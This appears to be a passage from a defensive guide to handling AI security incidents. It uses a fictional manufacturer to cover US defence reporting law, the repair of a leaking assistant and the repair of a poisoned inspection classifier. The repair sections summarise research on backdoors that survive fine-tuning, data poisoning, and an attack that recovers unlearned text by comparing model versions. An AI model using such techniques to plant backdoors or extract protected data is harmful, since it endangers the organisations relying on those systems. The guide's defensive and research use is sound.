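The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. The first, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the defence department to develop and implement an AI cybersecurity policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address threats including data leakage, model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. The section doesn't mention data poisoning, but it includes a call for standards to protect systems from corruption and unauthorised manipulation. It also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on the department's current practices and the gaps in them.

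According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering data poisoning, unintended exposure of systems or data, and procedures for reporting incidents. It must then amend DFARS, or do something similar, to make contractors follow the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. CMMC took years to come into effect after Congress first called for it.

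It isn't publicly clear how much of this the department has delivered. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still owed. The report and the status update both go to congressional committees, so the department could have delivered either without publishing it.

Neither section by itself requires a contractor to report anything. Section 1512 binds the department, and section 1513 applies to contractors only through new contract terms. Those terms would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department acquires, and would also cover that AI's weights and training data. Halvern uses its assistant and classifier for its own work, so the rules would probably not cover them unless Halvern supplied such a system to the department.

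### The proposed AI incident programme

A proposal for fiscal 2027 would create a reporting programme specifically for AI within the Defense Department. The May 2026 draft, in House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
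- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or a realistic test
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

A large enough performance drop would therefore count as an incident whatever its cause, and so would a near-miss. The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours. An official would decide whether each incident needed a department-wide, programme-level or local response. For incidents in the most serious category, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system continued in operational use.

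The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and says it is unclear who would have to report. It also finds the protection for contractors weaker than they might hope. The department couldn't take adverse contract action against someone "on the basis of that report alone", but it could seemingly still act on other evidence of the same fault.

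The programme wasn't law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and MeriTalk lists the incident programme among the bill's contents. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's own bill had failed on 14 July. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the two chambers reconciling their versions by October. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that the final package might appear within days. Until it does, contractors can't tell whether it keeps the programme.

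The same package also affects voluntary warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for renewal, notes that the act is due to expire in December 2026 and that the House bill would extend it through 2035. If the act lapses, Halvern would still have to file its required reports, but its lawyers might hesitate to let it warn other manufacturers about a suspicious supplier account.

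### Other laws that may apply

The DFARS clause doesn't replace other reporting duties, and one leak can fall under several. The table compares the clause with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military technology; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the US health-privacy law HIPAA; the EU AI Act; and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

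| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Is a performance drop enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS clause | A cyber incident affecting covered defence information or systems | 72 hours from discovery | No, unless actions through a network may have caused it |
| ITAR | Unauthorised release of controlled technical data to a foreign person | Mostly voluntary: first notice at once, details within 60 days. Immediate and mandatory for certain embargoed countries | No |
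| GDPR, Article 33 | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from becoming aware | No |
| HIPAA | Unpermitted use or disclosure of unsecured health information | People affected: 60 days from discovery at most. Government: the same for 500 people or more, otherwise within 60 days of the year's end | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days from becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it leads to serious harm of a listed kind |
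| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours from reasonably believing that it occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No, unless a cyber incident caused it |

Some of these dates are changing. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches that put people at high risk. CIRCIA's duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA had delayed its target for publishing that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Halvern's lawyers should confirm each date when they write the response plan and again when they open a case.

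CIRCIA could matter most to Halvern, because CISA's 2024 draft rule would cover contractors that must already report under the DFARS clause. Under the law, one report can satisfy both duties only if the agencies have an agreement and the reports contain substantially similar information. The AI Act probably won't apply to a classifier that inspects parts inside an American factory. HIPAA would matter mainly if records from Halvern's employee health plan reached the assistant.

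The AI Act is the only rule in the table that covers serious harm from an AI malfunction with no security breach. Under the other rules, a fall in accuracy becomes reportable only when Halvern has some sign of disclosure, unauthorised access or tampering. Its staff should therefore record both when the accuracy fell and when they found the first such sign.

### What an early report should state

An early report should separate what Halvern observed from what it suspects and what it hasn't checked. For the bracket labels, the main text could read:

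> On Thursday at 3 p.m., Halvern found that 188 training labels for an inspection model had changed from "defective" to "sound". The changes came from the account of an employee who was on leave. The model has since missed more cracked parts. Halvern suspects deliberate data poisoning but has not established who made the changes or why. The cause could also be an honest correction or a software fault. Halvern has checked the labelling system's logs and found no sign that controlled data left the company. It has not yet checked the document store. It has stopped retraining, blocked the account and copied the affected data. It will send an update by noon on Monday.

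The sentence about the logs matters because "no evidence of disclosure" means little if nobody has looked for any. The report does not name the inspector as a suspect because somebody else may have used the account. Halvern would add the affected contracts, systems and part numbers, whether defective parts have left the factory, and the details that DIBNet requires. A report about a leak should identify the specification by its number, because quoting the leaked text would create another copy to protect.

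Under the DFARS clause, the government treats the report as information created for the Defense Department. It may share the report outside the department, for example with law enforcement or with organisations that can help with the diagnosis. Halvern should mark trade secrets and details that identify the company, because the government must try to remove these before sharing the report if they aren't needed.

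### Early reporting and false alarms

Early reporting would burden both Halvern and the department. Halvern would pay for legal advice and 90 days of storage, and might have to explain itself to a worried customer. The department would have to read every report. Under the invented figures used earlier, a sudden performance drop alone gives a 1% probability of poisoning, so 99 of every 100 reports made at that point would be false alarms. That number would fall to about 83 if contractors waited for an unexplained change in the provenance record, and to about 12 if they waited for evidence as strong as the strange login.

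Where reporting is optional, a company can compare the costs directly. It should report if:

probability of poisoning × harm that an early warning would prevent > cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs $20,000 and an early warning would prevent $500,000 of harm. Reporting is then worthwhile if the probability of poisoning is above 4%. Halvern wouldn't report a performance drop alone, but it would report an unexplained change to the labels, which has a 17% probability of being poisoning. The harm is hard to estimate because much of it may fall on others. For example, the same supplier account might have sent photographs to three more manufacturers, none of which would know to check them.

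This calculation doesn't apply to mandatory reports. Once the facts fit the clause, Halvern has 72 hours to report, even if it thinks an honest mistake is more likely. A late report breaches the contract, and a company that hides an incident while certifying its security to the government may also face a fraud claim. Reporting is less risky than many managers fear, because under the defence purchasing rules a report is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security.

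A more serious objection is that early reports are often wrong. If Cloudflare had announced an attack in the first hour of its 2025 crash, it would have had to issue an embarrassing correction, but a report that described the crash and listed an attack as a possible cause would have stayed accurate. If Halvern's suspicion proves wrong, it should send an update with the ordinary cause and the evidence for it. It should still keep the copies for the full 90 days unless the department declines them sooner, because the clause doesn't shorten that period when a contractor changes its mind.

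## Repairing the system and testing the repair

Halvern still has two faulty systems. The assistant's weights contain a sentence from a controlled specification, and the classifier's training set contains photographs that an intruder probably added. Containment limits the harm for now, but outside users can't use the assistant and inspectors have to check every bracket by hand. A lasting repair has to correct the faults in the weights and the training set.

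| Cause | Lasting repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions | Correct them and rebuild the search index | Copies in weights, memory and logs |
| Memorised text | Retrain without the text | Older models that still contain it |
| Planted document | Delete it and rebuild the retrieval store | Notes or training examples based on it |
| Altered training data | Return to an earlier model, then retrain on cleaned data | Poison that nobody has found |
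| Backdoor in the vendor's model | Replace the model | The same backdoor, if the new model comes from the same source |

### Repairing a leak

Correcting the permissions fixed Tuesday's leak because the software no longer gives the passage to the model. Halvern should also look for other controlled files in shared folders, since somebody may have made the same mistake elsewhere. The memorised sentence needs a separate repair.

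An output filter could block the sentence whatever its source, but it would protect only people who reach the model through it, and a paraphrase might get past it. Halvern should remove the text and use a filter as a second layer of protection.

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model to remove the effect of certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text, whereas normal training lowers it. This takes far less compute than retraining a large model, but the text often remains recoverable.

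In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They had trained it on personal details from the Enron emails, such as email addresses. They asked the model for each detail directly, then fine-tuned it on 50 examples and asked again.

| Model | Details revealed when asked | After fine-tuning on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% |
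| After NPO, which trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| After RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the text | 0% | 18.3% |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

NPO passed the direct test but almost completely failed the second. RMU did much better, but the model's score on questions about ordinary news fell from 27.4 to 8.4. One method raised the share revealed on direct questioning to about 41%. Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left the information in earlier ones.

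Halvern could accidentally restore the text. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, describes experiments in which fine-tuning on other, harmless data brought back material that a model had supposedly unlearned. An assistant that passed its test in December might leak again after a routine update in January.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose the text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked models about invented authors and counted a leak if any of k answers implied the right one. A model unlearned with NPO leaked 21% of the time with one answer per question and 75% with 128. However, a model that had never trained on these invented authors scored 17% and 62%, because it could guess details such as a writer's subject. The difference of about 12 points at 128 answers is a better measure of what NPO failed to remove. Halvern needs a similar reference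 model when it tests short details such as a heating time.

An attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning can recover deleted text without already knowing any of it. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that first finds the tokens whose stored vectors changed, which gives a short list of words in the deleted text. It then assembles them into sentences, keeping those to which the old model assigns a high probability and the new one a much lower probability. Across six unlearning methods, it recovered 90% to 96% of the deleted texts word for word from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The researchers removed eight texts at a time in these tests. When they removed 128 at once, the attack recovered 71% to 74%.

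This creates a conflict, because Halvern keeps old models for rollback and as evidence. Retraining from scratch reduces the danger, but *TRACE* still recovered a small fraction of the texts exactly. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, 2025) also found that access to the earlier model could double the success of extraction from a retrained one in some cases. Halvern should protect the old fine-tuned weights as strictly as the specification, and delete them when it no longer needs them for the investigation or a legal duty.

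Retraining is still the best repair for the assistant. Halvern has to repeat only its own fine-tuning, not the vendor's pre-training, and its engineers have already shown with three test versions that this works.

They should go further and leave every controlled specification out of the fine-tuning set. Every user gets the same weights, so a contractor might extract any specification that the model has memorised. The retrieval store can supply the same documents and check each reader's permissions. The assistant may become worse at Halvern's vocabulary, and the 500 fixed questions should help to show whether it has.

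### Choosing a model from before the tampering

Rolling back the classifier is quick, but the last version with good scores may also have been trained on poisoned data. Although the altered labels entered only the latest training set, the intruder's computer had added the supplier's 40 photographs a month earlier.

| Classifier version | Altered labels | Supplier's 40 photographs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
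| Latest | Yes | Yes | Keep only as evidence |
| Previous four weeks | No | Yes | Avoid, because the photographs may contain a trigger |
| Five weeks old | No | No | Best candidate for rollback |

To find the candidate, engineers list everything linked to the intruder and search each version's training list for the earliest item. They also check which weights each training run started from. If Halvern continues training from last week's weights instead of starting from scratch, a new version can inherit a backdoor even if its own training list is clean.

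Tampering may have begun before the earliest case investigators know about. If access logs go back only 180 days, engineers can't use them to confirm that an older model is safe. They should also test the five-week-old version on recent, rechecked photographs and use it only as a stopgap, while inspectors continue to check brackets by hand.

### Cleaning the data and retraining

The lasting repair is to retrain from clean weights on cleaned data. Halvern corrects the 12 original mistakes and restores the 185 altered labels that two inspectors confirmed. It leaves out the other three altered photographs and everything that came through the supplier's account, unless it can get those photographs again from a trusted source.

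This removes more than the 40 suspicious photographs because partial cleaning can fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered part of the training data of image classifiers, 1% of it in most tests. Removing 80% of the altered images and retraining wasn't enough to undo the harm. This fits the small number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack.

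Unlearning might help when a company can find only some of the poison and can't afford to retrain. One method, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the weights that the identified poison influenced most. Goel and colleagues found that it could remove a backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but it failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. The method also lowered overall accuracy. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

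Unlearning is unreliable even when every poisoned example is known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one all the poisoned examples. No method could undo every kind of poisoning they tried on image classifiers and language models. Halvern already retrains its classifier every week, so it has little reason to risk relying on unlearning instead.

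Repairing a poisoned retrieval store doesn't require retraining the model unless the store's contents were also used as training data. Engineers delete the planted document, the passages extracted from it, and any cached answers or memory notes that repeat it. They then rebuild the index from original documents whose hashes and histories they have checked. Restoring a recent backup is faster, but the backup may contain the planted document.

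### Whether further training removes backdoors

If the vendor's foundation model has a backdoor, Halvern can't retrain the model from scratch. It could fine-tune the model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded under further clean training, but at different rates for three mixtures of clean and poisoned data. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a promising early result may not predict the later one.

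Some backdoors survive training meant to make a model safer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which a trigger still made models write vulnerable code after reinforcement learning intended to make them helpful, honest and harmless. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests P-Trojan, an attack in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that training on ordinary tasks pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on the backdoor.

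A more active approach is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the first backdoor's trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then reduced the first backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

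That is a good result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But Huang and colleagues could measure it only because they had planted the original backdoor themselves. They also found traces of the old trigger in the model's middle layers after its behaviour had returned to normal. Halvern could use the method to lower the risk while it looks for another foundation model, but it couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

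### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose engineers make 3,000 varied attempts to extract controlled text from the repaired assistant and see no leak. As with failed replays, the chance that n independent attempts all miss a leak with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 attempts produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one leak in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 similar questions a month would leak about once every two months. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts without a leak.

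The calculation applies only to the kind of attempt that the engineers sampled. If they tested single questions in English, they have no bound for long conversations or questions in German. The attempts must also differ. Thirty prompts repeated 100 times make 3,000 attempts but test only 30 wordings. If none causes a leak, up to 9.5% of similar wordings could still cause one.

The bound also depends on the share of leaks that the checking program recognises. If it recognises only 80%, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. Engineers should measure this share by mixing known leaks and paraphrases into the answers. They should also test with the same randomness settings as the live assistant, because Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model could appear leak-free under restrictive settings and leak under looser ones.

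Engineers should also repeat the token-probability calculation for a passage they already know. This calculation covers only that wording and prompt, but it can detect much smaller risks.

The same formula shows that Halvern's fixed test set is too small for the classifier. In the bad week, the classifier missed 10 of about 33 cracks, or 30%. If the repaired version catches all 40 cracks in the fixed set, the upper bound on its miss rate is 7%. The large fault is probably gone, but the miss rate may not be back to 1%. Catching 300 out of 300 would lower the bound to 1%. Halvern finds only about 33 cracked brackets a week, so engineers would need checked archive photographs that they have kept out of training.

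None of these tests covers an unknown trigger, such as a blue dot that no test photograph contains. Engineers can look for unusual features in the supplier's photographs and add them to pictures of cracked brackets, but they may choose the wrong features. A provenance record is better evidence if it shows that the new model was not trained on the suspect data and did not start from weights trained on that data.

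### Returning to service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attempts to reproduce the attack, red-team exercises (tests in which staff act as attackers), a phased return and heightened monitoring. It leaves each organisation to set its own limits. Halvern's could be:

| Requirement | Assistant | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The repair covers the permissions error and the memorised sentence | The repair covers the altered labels and all data from the suspect account |
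| Original fault | The passage's probability is no higher than in the reference models | Misses are back to about 1% in several training runs |
| Wider test | No leaks in 3,000 varied attempts | No misses among 300 archived cracks |
| Ordinary work | No significant loss on the 500 fixed questions | No significant loss on other parts and defects |
| If it fails again | Staff can block outside users at once | Inspectors can resume full checks the same day |
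| Approval | Incident commander and the person responsible for controlled data | Incident commander and head of quality |

A limit of zero misses is strict, since a classifier that misses 1% of cracks would have only a 5% chance of passing. Halvern should decide before the test what it will do after one or two misses, because changing the limit after seeing the result would defeat its purpose. It could accept three misses in 300, which would still put the upper bound at about 2.6%.

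Halvern would restore access to the assistant in stages, first to employees who may read every specification, then to one group of contractors, and finally to everyone. It could check every answer to outside users until it has reviewed 3,000, which takes 30 days at 100 questions a day. Inspectors would keep checking every bracket while the classifier runs alongside them, then check only a random sample. If there is one confirmed leak, or the miss rate exceeds the written limit, Halvern should return the affected system to the previous stage.

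### Closing a case without a cause

Some investigations never find the cause, which the AI Safety Institute attributes to the number of interacting parts in AI systems and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour. Keeping such a case open indefinitely helps no one, but a week without further problems is not enough to close it.

The waiting period should depend on how often the fault appeared. If it occurred at random about once every ten days, the chance of seeing none for 30 days would be about 5% even without a repair, so 30 days is a reasonable minimum. The system has to do its normal work during that time, since a fault that appears only with outside users can't recur while they are blocked.

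Halvern could close an unexplained case if it has also done the following:

- checked every cause on its list and recorded which ones the evidence excludes, and which ones it couldn't test
- replaced the parts it couldn't clear, for example by retraining from trusted data
- assigned someone to accept the remaining risk in writing
- listed what would reopen the case, such as the same error after another retraining.

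Investigators then record the final cause as "unexplained". They keep the evidence for at least as long as the law or a contract requires, because a later case may explain this one.

### Correcting the classification

New evidence can also show that the original classification was wrong. Investigators should add a dated correction that gives the reason, and leave the old entry readable. If they replaced Monday's "suspected" with Tuesday's "confirmed", a reviewer couldn't judge whether staff acted sensibly on what they knew on Monday.

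Suppose a colleague later admits to borrowing the inspector's account and changing the bracket labels by mistake, and the computer's records support this. Halvern would change the probable cause from poisoning to honest error. The case would still be an AI security incident under Halvern's definition, because somebody made an unapproved change to the training data. Its severity would stay the same.

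The correction has to reach everyone who relied on the old classification. Halvern would update its report to the Defense Department, tell the supplier whose account it had treated as suspect, and remove the case from its count of poisonings. If the case stayed in the count, investigators would overestimate the probability of an attack at the start of the next investigation. The 40 photographs would need a separate explanation before engineers put them back in the training set.
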